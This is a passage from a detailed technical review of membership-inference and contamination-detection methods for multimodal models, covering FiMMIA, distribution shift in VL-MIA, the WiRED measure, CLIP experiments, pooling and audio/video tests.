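However, M and M_leak differ in more than whether they have seen a given item. Fine-tuning on thousands of benchmark questions also teaches a model their format, their subject matter and, in this case, more Russian, which may change how it responds to any similar question, seen or unseen. A classifier trained to tell the two models apart may therefore detect that a model was tuned on the task, whether or not it memorized the item. Song and colleagues found a measurable effect of such familiarity in the model they tuned on ScienceQA's training split.

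Emelyanov and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. They write that adapting the models to a "vastly new domain" may have raised the detection rates, since few multimodal models are trained with a focus on Russian. They accepted this because the new domain also made the original models less likely to have seen the data.

The evaluation does not separate memory of an item from familiarity with the task. The researchers split each dataset at random and tested the detector on a tenth of it, but the paper doesn't make clear whether M_leak had trained on that tenth. If it had, the labels are correct, but M_leak learned the items and the task at the same time. If it had not, the items labelled as leaked were never in its training data, and a high AUC would show that the detector responds to task tuning alone. The fine-tuning commands in ai-forever's repository take separate training and test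 files, which fits the second case but doesn't establish it.

The missing control is a model tuned on the same task but not on the tested items. Neither the paper nor the code's documentation describes one. It would be fairly cheap to add:

- Split a benchmark at random into halves A and B.
- Tune one copy of the model on A and another on B.
- For items in A, label the first copy's losses 1 and the second copy's losses 0. For items in B, do the reverse.

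Both copies would then have learned the format, the language and the subject, so a detector could tell them apart only by what they retained about particular items. Singh's LeakScale uses this design to measure how exposure affects accuracy.

Without the control, FiMMIA's results show that it can distinguish a model tuned on a benchmark from the same model before tuning. This may be enough for the private parts of MERA Multi, since outsiders should not be able to tune on them, but it is not enough for a benchmark such as ScienceQA, which has a public training split that developers may legitimately use.

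### Detection rates and transfer between models

The experiments cover ten open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Emelyanov and colleagues trained a detector on each model and its fine-tuned copy, then tested it on that pair and on other pairs. The average AUC was 88.7% for images, 88.4% for video and 81.3% for audio.

These averages combine easy and hard cases. The table below separates them, counting all versions of Qwen, LLaVA and Gemma as one family each.

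| Medium | Same model | Other model, same family | Other family | Average over all pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 97.9% | 89.6% | 85.8% | 88.7% |
| Video | 99.0% | 99.6% | 77.5% | 88.4% |
| Audio | 93.9% | 68.7% | | 81.3% |

The detectors work very well on the models they were trained on, and the image detectors mostly transfer well to other models. The detector trained on LLaVA-NeXT reached at least 90% on all five other image models. Results for video and audio vary more and are based on less data. A tenth of the data is about 2,070 items for images but only 360 for audio and 250 for video.

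The paper states that every result exceeds 65%, but its own tables contain four that do not:

| Detector trained on | Tested on | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Qwen2.5-VL-3B (video) | 63.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B (video) | 53.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (video) | 56.2% |
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | Qwen2-Audio-7B | 61.3% |

All three of these detectors scored 100% on their own model, so a perfect score there is a poor predictor of how a detector will do on other models. Transfer can also work well in only one direction. Detectors trained on the Qwen video models reached 91% to 97% on the LLaVA video models, but those trained on the LLaVA video models reached only 54% to 72% on the Qwen ones.

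Some detectors have a respectable AUC on a model they weren't trained on but catch few leaked items there when false positives have to be rare. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the image detectors caught 85% to 98% of the leaked items on their own models. The detector trained on Qwen2-VL-7B had an AUC of 77.7% on Gemma-3-4B but caught only 7.2% of leaked items there, when guessing would catch 5%. For the transfer with an AUC of 53.6%, the paper gives a true-positive rate of 60.0%. Those two figures can't both be right, because catching 60% at that false-positive rate implies an AUC of at least 57% (0.60 × 0.95). The intended true-positive rate may have been 6.0%.

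Even the successful transfers are to models tuned in the same way on the same data. They show that different models respond similarly to this kind of tuning, but not whether a detector would work on a model exposed to the items in some other way.

### The comparison with MM-Detect

The closest thing to a test on naturally trained models uses English data. Emelyanov and colleagues applied a detector trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with only Russian items to four other models, using COCO captions, MMStar and ScienceQA. Nobody knows for certain which of these items the models had seen, so the researchers compared the results with those of MM-Detect, a test by Song and colleagues that counts a drop in a model's score on altered items as leakage.

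The table shows the share of items that FiMMIA classified as leaked, with MM-Detect's change in score in brackets. A negative change means MM-Detect flags the dataset.

| Model | COCO | MMStar | ScienceQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-vision | 0% (+0.5) | 6% (+3.2) | 10% (+0.7) |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0% (−1.9) | 0% (+3.3) | 0% (+0.1) |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58% (−0.6) | 13% (+2.8) | 21% (+1.3) |
| Fuyu-8B | 22% (+1.0) | 1.1% (−1.2) | 19% (−0.5) |

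FiMMIA's share exceeds 10% in two of the four cases that MM-Detect flags (LLaVA on COCO and Fuyu on ScienceQA) and in three of the eight that it clears. The two methods therefore agree in 7 of 12 cases, when chance would produce about 6.3 given how often each one flags a dataset. These figures don't support the paper's description of the methods as "almost entirely in agreement", or its statement that FiMMIA's share exceeds 10% in most of the cases that MM-Detect flags. The paper prints Fuyu's share on MMStar as 0.011, the only entry with three decimals. If that is a misprint for 0.11, the methods agree in 8 cases, which is still weak evidence with so few comparisons.

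This disagreement doesn't show which method is wrong, and MM-Detect's small changes in score may be noisy. But FiMMIA's results depend strongly on the model. LLaVA exceeds 10% on all three datasets, while Qwen-VL-Chat is at 0% on each. That could reflect real differences in training data, or the detector could be misclassifying some models' ordinary responses as signs of leakage. LLaVA's 58% on COCO could also come from its tuning data, which include COCO photographs with machine-written descriptions. A detector that responds to task tuning would give a high figure on COCO even for captions that LLaVA had never seen.

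### Is the output a probability?

A detector's probabilities are calibrated if they match actual frequencies, so about 80% of the items that receive 0.8 should be members. Emelyanov and colleagues report AUCs and true-positive rates, which depend only on how the items rank, and don't check calibration. There are good reasons to doubt that the output would be calibrated for a suspect model.

Half of the classifier's training examples carry the label 1, so its outputs assume that leaked and clean cases are equally common. Suppose an output of 0.8 is correct under that assumption, but only 10% of a benchmark's items leaked. Bayes' rule then gives

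(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.31

If 1% leaked, the probability is 0.04. The tester rarely knows the leaked share in advance, and estimating it is often the purpose of the test.

Averaging the classifier's outputs over the copies also doesn't show how strong the combined evidence is. If the classifier outputs 0.6 for each of the 24 copies, the average is 0.6. If the copies were independent evidence, they would combine to odds of 1.5²⁴, or about 17,000 to 1. They are far from independent because all 24 comparisons share the same original text and loss, so the right probability is somewhere between 0.6 and near certainty.

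A suspect model's loss may also be more sensitive to altered text in general. In the invented example, suppose a third model has never seen the splash question but its loss changes twice as much as the original model's. Its loss differences are −0.20, −0.70, −0.40 and −1.00. The last three are the same as the fine-tuned copy's, so with the same μ and σ the classifier would give them the same high outputs.

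Normalisation is meant to prevent this, and the paper computes μ and σ for each dataset and model. But if the tester computes them from the suspect model's own losses, subtracting the mean also removes any effect that all the items share. A completely leaked benchmark would then have an average z of zero, just like a clean one. Computing μ and σ from other models preserves the shared effect but brings back the problem of scale.

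Similar difficulties affect simpler tests. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) reports that earlier methods worked well on some models, such as Pythia-6.9B, but poorly on others, such as the smaller Pythia-1.4B. It attributes this to thresholds that don't carry over consistently between models and datasets.

The type of training probably matters most. FiMMIA learns from items used in a short final round of tuning, which the repository's example commands set to five passes. An item that appeared once in pretraining should have a much weaker effect on the model. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested several attacks on text-only models trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and found that the attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They attribute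 this partly to training with few passes over a very large dataset. FiMMIA would probably give low outputs both to items seen only in pretraining and to items never seen.

The output is therefore best used as a score for ranking items or comparing versions of one model. Emelyanov and colleagues recommend training a new detector for each dataset and language where possible. That makes the data match, but the tester also needs reference models that were trained in the same way as the suspect model and whose training items are known. For most closed models, nobody outside the developer has these.

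### Access, media and cost

The researchers tested only LoRA tuning and note that results may differ for full fine-tuning and pretraining. FiMMIA also needs the model's loss on texts the tester chooses, which many closed systems do not provide. The paper suggests estimating losses from the few highest token probabilities but leaves this for later releases.

In the main experiments the pictures, recordings and videos stayed the same, so the detector relied on how the model reacted to changes in wording. If a photograph had leaked without its question, this version would have little to detect. The code can now also alter the media and pass media embeddings to the classifier. Kudriashov reports that unusual alterations, such as inverting an image's colours, produce a stronger signal, but gives no figures.

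Testing one dataset took about ten hours on a single GPU. Each item requires 25 loss computations, one for the original text and one for each of its 24 copies, so a benchmark with 1,500 items requires 37,500. Fine-tuning a copy of the model and training the detector require further computation. *AttenMIA* (2026) criticises semantic attacks in general for requiring a lot of computation and being hard to interpret.

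### Do training items sit at local minima of the loss?

A common explanation for why altered copies reveal membership is that training lowers the loss at each training item. The item should therefore end up at a local minimum of the loss as a function of the input, where any small change to the item raises the loss. Zhang and colleagues' derivation of Min-K%++ relies on the same idea, stated in terms of local maxima of the likelihood.

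The idea can be tested mathematically. Let x be the vectors that represent the text inside the model, and move x a small distance ε in a random direction v. The loss changes by approximately

L(x + εv) − L(x) ≈ ε vᵀ∇L(x) + ½ε² vᵀHv

where ∇L is the slope and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. If the components of v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the slope term averages out over many random directions. The average of vᵀHv is the trace of H, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. This way of estimating a trace is called Hutchinson's estimator. Each eigenvalue gives the curvature in one direction, and at a local minimum none of them can be negative. If the theory is right, members should have larger traces than non-members, and comparing an item with its altered copies would be a rough way of measuring this.

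In unpublished follow-up work, Kudriashov found that Hutchinson's estimator fails as a detector. On GPT-J-6B, a text-only model, it distinguished members from non-members no better than chance, with an AUC of about 50%, and did worse than even the weakest tests based on altered texts. Kudriashov also computed the ten leading eigenvalues, out of roughly 500,000, for several multimodal models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. These eigenvalues were both positive and negative, and looked the same for members and non-members.

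The eigenvalues are stronger evidence against the theory than the chance-level AUC. The AUC could also be at chance because GPT-J had retained too little about those items for any test to find. The better results from altered texts might then come from distribution shift, as Duan and colleagues found for other apparent successes on language models. A single negative eigenvalue, however, rules out a local minimum. If the eigenvalues were 3, 1 and −2, the trace would be positive, but the loss would still curve downwards in one direction.

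Kudriashov argues that the formula doesn't apply to edited words. It describes very small steps, whereas replacing a word is a large jump. Deleting or duplicating a word also changes the number of tokens, so the two texts no longer have the same number of dimensions. FiMMIA doesn't depend on the theory, because its classifier learns from measured loss differences. Kudriashov knows of no formal analysis that explains why these differences reveal tuning. One simple explanation may be that a model that has learned a particular sequence of words predicts each word from the ones before it, so changing one word worsens its predictions for the words that follow.

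## Do high detection rates show that a model saw the data?

A high AUC shows that a test can tell two groups of examples apart. It is evidence about training only if the groups don't differ systematically in some other way, such as the age of their photographs. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. Many of the high detection rates for multimodal models come from VL-MIA, where the shift is so large that a simple classifier can separate members from non-members almost perfectly without querying a model.

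### Sorting the images without the model

VL-MIA's Flickr part compares 300 COCO photographs (members) with 300 recent ones from the photo-sharing site Flickr (non-members). COCO's photographs also come from Flickr but were collected before 2014, so the two groups are more than a decade apart. The DALL-E part is the same size. Its members come from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and its non-members are pictures that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E made from the members' captions.

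A photograph newer than the model, or a picture generated for the test, can't have been in the training data, so the non-member labels are reliable. But non-members chosen this way also differ from members in date or origin.

Zhu and colleagues used a blind baseline, a classifier that sees only the data, to measure how much this reveals about membership. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a small image classifier, on half of the images in each part and tested it on the other half. On the Flickr part, it reached an AUC of 99.1% and caught 97.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. On the DALL-E part, the figures were 87.4% and 49.1%.

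They then looked for the differences behind these results. For the Flickr part, they ran an object detector with 1,203 categories over the pictures and trained another classifier on the object counts alone. Its AUC was 82.0%. COCO has more wildlife, such as giraffes, and more natural scenes, while the newer photographs show more man-made objects, such as ships.

Object counts were nearly useless on the DALL-E part (53.2%), as one would expect when both groups share their captions. The difference there lies in fine texture. A Fourier transform F breaks a picture down into patterns that range from coarse to fine. Zhu and colleagues divided these patterns into ten frequency bands and computed the average strength of each band Bᵢ:

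Eᵢ = (1/|Bᵢ|) Σ |F(u, v)|, summed over the frequencies (u, v) in Bᵢ

A linear classifier that received only these ten numbers reached an AUC of 99.6%.

EfficientNet-B0 scored only 87.4% on the same pictures, so a blind baseline can miss much of a shift. A score near 100% proves that a shift exists, but a score near 50% could mean that this particular classifier missed it.

Emelyanov and colleagues built their blind baselines from hand-designed features such as colour histograms and local texture patterns. This avoids using a large pretrained network, whose own training data may include some of the photographs. They compared the baselines with the best results published by other researchers on the same data.

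| VL-MIA data | Best published AUC | Blind baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flickr, original set | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Flickr, 2,000 pictures | 74.0% | 98.6% |
| Flickr, 10,000 pictures | | 99.3% |
| DALL-E | 84.0% | 99.9% |
| Tuning answers, shorter | 96.2% | 84.9% |
| Tuning answers, longer | 99.3% | 95.5% |

Enlarging the Flickr set does not remove the problem, because the extra pictures have the same difference in age. The last two rows concern text from LLaVA's instruction tuning, with GPT-4 answers as non-members. ModRényi's AUC of 99.3% on this text is among the highest in the literature, but a classifier given only the text comes within four points of it. Emelyanov and colleagues found only one image collection mostly free of shift, LAION-MI, which was made for testing image generators. Their baseline identified 1.1% of its members at a false-positive rate of 1%.

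Researchers continue to use VL-MIA. Li, Lu and colleagues reported an AUC of 82.1% on its Flickr part in 2026. *DistractMIA*, also from 2026, uses both parts and describes the DALL-E part as reducing the effect of the difference in dates. The DALL-E part does reduce that effect in the pictures' subject matter, but the generated pictures can be identified by their texture.

### Separating images that have the same status

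A blind baseline learns from labelled examples, which most membership tests do not. Its success shows that the images are easy to separate, but a test based on the model's responses might still be detecting something other than the differences the baseline uses. Zhu and colleagues checked this by regrouping VL-MIA's images so that both groups in each comparison had the same membership status. One comparison is between members from COCO and members from LAION, and the other is between two groups of non-members, the new Flickr photographs and DALL-E's pictures. A test that detects only whether the model was trained on an image should score about 50% on both.

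The table shows the highest AUC among six scores based on token probabilities, computed on either the instruction or the model's description. The last row is for a matched set, described below.

| Images compared | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-OneVision | Molmo | Cambrian-1 | Image classifier alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VL-MIA Flickr | 66.6% | 95.5% | 69.3% | 68.4% | 99.1% |
| VL-MIA DALL-E | 71.8% | 78.7% | 67.8% | 94.9% | 87.4% |
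| All members | 84.8% | 90.9% | 82.0% | 76.8% | 97.3% |
| All non-members | 79.9% | 90.5% | 81.3% | 84.4% | 99.6% |
| Matched COCO images | 54.3% | 56.8% | 54.9% | 56.1% | 49.0% |

On three of the four models, the scores separated one set of non-members from another better than they separated members from non-members in the Flickr part. The comparison between non-members is the cleaner of the two, because the models may have trained more often on the COCO members than on the LAION members, or the reverse. Taking the best of 12 combinations inflates every figure somewhat, but the matched row was selected the same way and stays below 57%.

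A shift also undermines real audits, because testers set their thresholds on images whose status they know. Suppose a tester used DALL-E's pictures as the known non-members and accepted a 5% false-positive rate. MaxRényi-K% on LLaVA-OneVision would then flag 63.3% of the new Flickr photographs as members, although the model had trained on none of them.

### WiRED, a measure of the shift

Zhu and colleagues propose a number that testers can compute before they query any model. WiRED (Wasserstein Ratio of Embedded Representations) relies on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the points of one group to turn it into another. For groups of single numbers, the simplest version is easy to compute: sort both groups, pair them off in order and average the gaps. The groups {1, 2, 4} and {2, 3, 7} have gaps of 1, 1 and 3, so their distance is 1.67. Images have many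 features, so WiRED projects the features onto random directions, computes the distance along each one and averages the results. It then compares two distances:

WiRED = distance(half of group 1, equal-sized sample of group 2) / distance(half of group 1, other half of group 1)

A value near 1 means that the groups differ about as much as two random halves of one group. WiRED computes the value twice, once with features from a pretrained image classifier, which capture subject matter, and once with the frequency bands, and keeps the higher result. This takes about ten seconds for 600 images. The Flickr part of VL-MIA scores 2.10 and the DALL-E part scores 3.00.

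WiRED detects large shifts better than slight ones. For table images from Molmo's training data, WiRED was 0.94, which suggests no shift, but an image classifier reached an AUC of 57.1%. For diagram images, WiRED was higher, at 1.22, but the classifier was at chance. With only 300 images in each group, either measure can be off by this much, so computing both makes sense.

### What remains when the images match

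The surest way to avoid a shift is to split one collection at random and train on only one part. Model developers seldom do this on purpose, but many train on public datasets that already have training and test splits. For all four models, Zhu and colleagues used 300 images from COCO's training split as members and 300 from its test split as non-members. No test exceeded an AUC of 60%. The AUC of MaxRényi-K% on LLaVA-OneVision's descriptions fell from 95.5% on the Flickr part to 56.8% on COCO. With groups of this size, an AUC has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the best results could reflect a slight signal or chance from trying many combinations.

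They also tried six datasets from instruction tuning, which the models had less time to forget. The highest AUC was 58.7%, on questions about infographics, where the image classifier alone reached 57.0%.

In these experiments, a random split of COCO determines which photographs were used in the later stages of training, but the vision encoder may have been trained on every photograph. Miyamoto and colleagues therefore built a LLaVA-style model with an encoder whose training images are public. Their benchmark, OpenLVLM-MIA, has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members for each of three stages: encoder pretraining, projector training and instruction tuning. The non-members for the first two stages come from COYO, a web collection from about the same time as the training data, and those for instruction tuning come from a validation split.

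Ten variants of perplexity, Min-K% and MaxRényi-K% gave AUCs between 40.7% and 52.7% across the three stages. At a false-positive rate of 5%, none detected more than 7.8% of members.

Miyamoto and colleagues describe this as indistinguishable from guessing. That fits instruction tuning, where the AUCs lie between 48.4% and 52.7%, but it doesn't quite fit the projector stage, where the lowest AUC, 40.7%, is about seven standard errors below 50%. The likely cause is a remaining shift between the training images and COYO, since a classifier that used only image features reached 58.3% at this stage, compared with 51.5% for instruction tuning. (The same classifier reached 94.9% on VL-MIA's Flickr part.) Duplicates may have had a slight opposite effect, weakening the results. The researchers removed duplicates by comparing file fingerprints, which miss resized copies, so a few non-members may have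 been in the training data.

### Encoders trained on image-caption pairs

Many multimodal models use CLIP as their vision encoder. Its contrastive training places matching images and captions close together in a shared space and moves mismatched ones apart. A tester with access to the encoder can measure the similarity between an image and its caption without asking a language model for a description, and treat a high value as a sign that the pair was in the training data.

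*Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP* (Gomez, 2026) repeated a common test of these attacks, in which the members come from LAION and the non-members from other collections, including COCO. Published attacks had AUCs of roughly 75% to 94%, while a classifier that used only the words of the captions reached 98.4%.

For a fair test, Gomez trained new CLIP models on part of a single shuffled web collection and held back the rest. The resulting benchmark, CLIP-MIA-Bench, has 27,000 members and 27,000 non-members, all processed the same way. On the model trained with 400 million pairs, the caption classifier fell to 50.1%, and the published attacks scored between 50.1% and 51.3%.

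The best result was 53.5%, from Gomez's own method, which uses the loss and its gradient, so it requires access to the model's internals. Gomez reports that it was the only method reliably above chance. That is doubtful, since a method that measures the model's uncertainty reached 52.6%, which would also be above chance if its margin of error is also about 0.6 points. Neither result would help much in practice. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Gomez's method identified 1.75% of members.

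Gomez also derives how the signal should shrink as the training set grows:

1. The training loss is an average over N pairs, so each pair contributes at most a constant times 1/N to the weight update in one pass over the data.
2. After T passes, its total contribution is at most a constant times T/N.
3. A small change in the weights changes the similarity of an image and its caption by a proportionally small amount.

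The average difference in similarity between members and non-members should therefore be at most proportional to T/N. The proof assumes one update per pass, unlike real training, so the experiment is stronger evidence. When models were trained for 32 passes, the similarity test's AUC was 94.1% with 4 million training pairs, 62.5% with 40 million and 51.1% with 400 million.

If the scores of both groups follow normal curves with standard deviation σ and their means differ by Δ, the AUC is

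AUC = Φ(Δ / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Under this formula, a tenfold smaller gap turns 62.5% into 51.3%, very close to the observed 51.1%. The step from 4 million to 40 million fits less well, because the same rule would put the smallest model near 100%. Either way, an attack that succeeds on a model trained with a few million pairs tells us little about one trained with hundreds of millions.

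### Text that remains detectable

Detection methods do not always score near chance, at least on text. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Min-K%, tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of text-only models with public training data. They matched members and non-members on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. They rejected any non-member if the training data contained 20% or more of its 13-token sequences. A classifier that used only word counts scored between 48% and 52%.

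Perplexity corrected by zlib had the best average AUC, 68%. The best of the trained detectors did equally well, but fell to 61% on kinds of text it had not trained on.

GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems, was an exception. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the zlib-corrected score separated its training items from held-out ones with an AUC of 99%. Repetition alone doesn't explain this. General web pages in the test occurred nine times in the training data on average, yet the more effective methods reached an AUC of only 62% on them. The same methods reached 90% on a version of GSM8K with worked reasoning, whose items occurred 1.25 times on average. Reworded copies of popular problems, which exact counts would miss, might account for some of the difference.

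Many benchmark items resemble GSM8K more than web pages because people wrote them for a purpose and in a fixed format. The text of a multimodal benchmark item may therefore be easier to detect than its picture. However, Tong and colleagues got near-chance results from the questions and options of ScienceQA's training items.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues also show that a shift can hide a signal as well as imitate one. When they replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones, the AUC on mathematical web pages rose by 29 points for perplexity and fell by 31 for the zlib-corrected score. A tester therefore can't correct for a shift by subtracting a fixed amount.

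### Is the signal visible inside the model?

The tests so far rely on a model's outputs, which may not reveal traces inside it. Zhu and colleagues therefore recorded the vectors that the vision encoder and language model compute while the model describes a picture. They trained three kinds of classifier, or probe, to recognize members from these vectors: a linear one, a small neural network, and one that learns how much weight to give each token.

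On the matched COCO images, average AUCs ranged from about 50% to 65%. LLaVA-OneVision had the highest, and its training data include several datasets built on COCO's photographs, so repetition may have made the images easier to detect. Probes on earlier layers did slightly worse, and even on the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, the probes failed to distinguish members from non-members. On the infographics, a linear probe reached 73%, but that set also showed signs of a distribution shift.

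The information may still be present even though the probes performed poorly. The vectors have thousands of dimensions, and the probes learned from only a few hundred images, so a probe trained on more images might find a pattern that these missed.

Zhu and colleagues tried to settle this by estimating the lowest error that any classifier could achieve with these vectors, known as the Bayes error. If 70% of the images with a certain vector are members, the best guess for such an image is "member", and it is wrong 30% of the time. In general, the Bayes error is

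β = E[1 − maxₖ p(y = k | x)]

where x is the vector and y is the membership status. For two equally large groups, it is 0% if the vectors separate them completely and 50% if they reveal nothing.

Most estimates fell between 20% and 30%, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as an upper limit on what membership inference could achieve. But their check shows that the estimate is unreliable. They applied the same procedure to the COCO images using vectors from EfficientNet, which had trained on neither group. Those vectors contain no information about membership, so the procedure should have given 50%, but it gave 22.3%.

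The cause is probably the small sample. The procedure looks for regions where neighbouring images share a label and treats the label there as certain. Among a few hundred images in a space with many dimensions, neighbours often share a label by chance. An estimated error of 20% to 30% is therefore compatible with a true error close to 50%, and it can't establish a limit on future methods. It also doesn't apply to methods that use other information, such as the loss on the true training text. The useful result is that, by this measure, the models' internal vectors separate members from non-members about as well as vectors that can't reflect membership.

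### Why so little signal remains

The first of Zhu and colleagues' three reasons is that recent models often make a single pass over a huge dataset. Gomez's results suggest that the size of the dataset matters more than the number of passes, since 32 passes over 400 million pairs still left almost no detectable signal. The signal may well be stronger when a model makes many passes over a small dataset. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that developers often fine-tune robot-control models this way.

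Another reason is that the tester usually doesn't know what text the model was trained on. Developers replace the short, noisy captions from the web with better ones. Other models wrote 99.8% of what LLaVA-OneVision's developers call high-quality knowledge data, and Molmo's captions came from people's spoken descriptions. A tester who has only the picture must score the model's own description of it, which drifts further from the training caption with every word.

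The third reason, as in the earlier example of the two road signs, is that differences between pictures drown out the trace of training.

Training a model to reason may weaken the signal further. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that after brief reinforcement learning, the average AUC of a loss test on contaminated text-only models fell from about 75% to 61%, while most of the score inflation remained. Reasoning can also provide new evidence. In one example from *When Reasoning Leaks Membership* (2026), a model's detailed reasoning about a passage included signs that it recalled the source, but a compressed version lost most of them. Many closed systems show users only a summary of the reasoning, if anything.

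### Repeated fine-tuning and the true training text

Zhu and colleagues then eased each obstacle in turn to see whether the signal came back. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA on images from ChartQA (charts) or DocVQA (scanned documents), paired with descriptions written by LLaVA-OneVision. The table shows the results for perplexity. "Caught" is the share of members detected at a 5% false-positive rate.

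| Exposure and text scored | ChartQA AUC | ChartQA caught | DocVQA AUC | DocVQA caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 passes, model's own description | 60.8% | 16.3% | 65.2% | 18.7% |
| 3 passes, true training text | 78.2% | 8.3% | 75.3% | 19.0% |

Zhu and colleagues report that the test that reached 60.8% was near chance in the early training passes. The images were the same throughout, so further training must have caused the rise. Without the early results, the 60.8% might seem to be mostly distribution shift, because an image classifier reached 57.7% on ChartQA.

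The true training text made a much larger difference to the AUC. On ChartQA, however, perplexity caught only 8.3% of members at the strict threshold, which was barely better than guessing and lower than without the true text. A method can therefore reach an AUC of 78% and still be almost unable to identify individual items with confidence.

These results are encouraging for benchmark audits because benchmarks publish their questions and often their answers, so the tester already has the true text if a developer trained on the items unchanged. The comparison is limited, though, because Zhu and colleagues scored whole descriptions, whereas the answer to a multiple-choice item may be one letter. They also combined the true text with three passes of fine-tuning on a small dataset, so the experiment doesn't show how well detection with the true text would work after ordinary training.

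### Pooling many items

Averaging scores over many items can make a small difference detectable. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 1.00 among both members and non-members, and members average 0.18 lower. The AUC for a single item is about 55%. The average over 100 independent items has a standard deviation of 0.10, because averaging n items divides the standard deviation by √n. The gap is still 0.18, which is now nearly two standard deviations.

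| Items averaged | AUC | Member sets caught at 5% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55% | 7% |
| 10 | 66% | 14% |
| 100 | 90% | 56% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

This suits benchmarks, which often have 1,000 items or more. The result applies to the whole set and doesn't identify which items leaked. If only a fifth leaked, the average gap is a fifth as large, and the tester needs 25 times as many items to reach the same AUC.

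Pooling amplifies a distribution shift in the same way. A shift that gives an AUC of only 52% for single items gives 94% for sets of 1,000. A test on sets therefore needs non-members that match the benchmark much more closely than a test on single items does. The results in *DistractMIA* suggest the effect of a poor match. On VL-MIA's Flickr part, the AUC of plain perplexity for LLaVA rises from 63.7% with one picture to 89.8% with 10 and 96.8% with 30. Starting from the single-picture AUC, the normal-curve formula predicts 87% and 97%, whatever caused the difference.

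Zhu and colleagues tested pooling on their matched data, and it markedly improved detection on LLaVA-OneVision. Their procedure may exaggerate the improvement, because they repeatedly drew sets of up to 100 images from the same small pools. Two random pools of 300 images typically differ in average score by about 0.08 standard deviations by chance. Every set drawn from those pools carries the same chance difference, which for sets of 100 is enough to produce an AUC of about 72% (or 28% if the difference is in the other direction). Drawing each set from fresh images would avoid this problem.

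Hu and colleagues split their data at random, so their results are better evidence that pooling can detect multimodal training data. But the member data came from the last stage of training, where any signal should be strongest.

### What a single flagged item means

Even a valid test can mislead if leaked items are rare. Take a test that catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 5% of non-members, which is slightly better than most of the results on matched COCO images. If a share p of all items are members, the probability that a flagged item is a member is

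0.10p / (0.10p + 0.05(1 − p))

Suppose a test flags 10% of the items a model was trained on (members) and 5% of the items it was not. Researchers usually evaluate tests on sets in which half of the items are members. In such a set, a flagged item has a 67% probability of being a member. If one item in twenty is a member, the probability is about 10%. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, the test would then flag 5 of the 50 leaked items and about 48 of the 950 clean ones.

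A flag roughly doubles the odds that an item leaked, but those odds were 1 to 19 before the test, so they are still only about 2 to 19 afterwards. Even if the test caught every leaked item, a flagged item would have only a 51% chance of having leaked if the test still flagged 5% of the clean ones.

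## Can audio and video be tested in the same way?

Audio and video can mostly be tested in the same way as images, because they reach the language model in much the same form. But a recording has more features that can reveal which dataset it came from, such as the voice, microphone and length. It is also harder to tell whether two recordings are the same item.

The speech recognizers that Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) built for *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* use an encoder and a projector, as most image models do. The only difference is that they join every five consecutive encoder vectors into one before projecting them.

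Video needs an extra step because processing every frame would take too much computation. Most models take a small sample of frames, often evenly spaced, and then compress the vectors from each one, according to *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen evenly spaced frames from a five-minute video are about 19 seconds apart. A model can therefore train on a video without receiving any frame from the two seconds that a benchmark question is about.

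### A clip, a file or a speaker

Suppose a benchmark asks about a 20-second clip from a radio interview. The training data might contain that clip with the same question, that clip with another question, a different part of the interview, or another interview with the same guest. Whether the model has "seen the item" depends on which of these we count as a match.

*AudioTrace* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model was trained on a recording, regardless of the question and answer paired with it. Each training example consists of a recording a, a question q and an answer y, and a recording is a member if the training data D contain (a, q, y) for at least one pair (q, y). A recording of an interview is therefore a member even if the model was trained only to transcribe it and never on the benchmark's question.

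*Redirecting Teacher Supervision* (2026), a paper on training video models, reports that six training records used the same five videos as five questions in MVBench, a video benchmark. The researchers found the overlap by comparing file hashes, which are fingerprints computed from a file's contents. The questions differed, and the researchers did not verify whether the crops or sampled frames matched. Whether the five items count as leaked therefore depends on whether sharing a video file is enough or the question must match too. Excluding those items changed one model's accuracy from 65.025% to 65.006%, but five items out of 4,000 could hardly have changed it much.

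Comparing file names is a weaker check than comparing hashes. *Reinforcing Consistency in Video MLLMs with Structured Rewards* (2026) found no overlap between the names of its training videos and those of 8,193 benchmark videos. This search would have missed a renamed copy or another clip cut from the same footage.

Earlier work on speech recognition tested whether a model had trained on particular utterances or speakers. Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features*, trained a recognizer for 60 passes on 300 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. For the utterance test, they took members and non-members from the same speakers, so that recognizing a speaker could not reveal membership. A classifier that used the loss on each recording, with and without added noise, reached an AUC of 94%. For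 the speaker test, they used only utterances that the recognizer had not trained on and tested whether it had trained on others by the same person. The best AUC was 85%. Both figures come from a classifier trained on the target model itself. When the classifier was trained on a model with a different architecture, the best AUCs were 81% for utterances and 79% for speakers.

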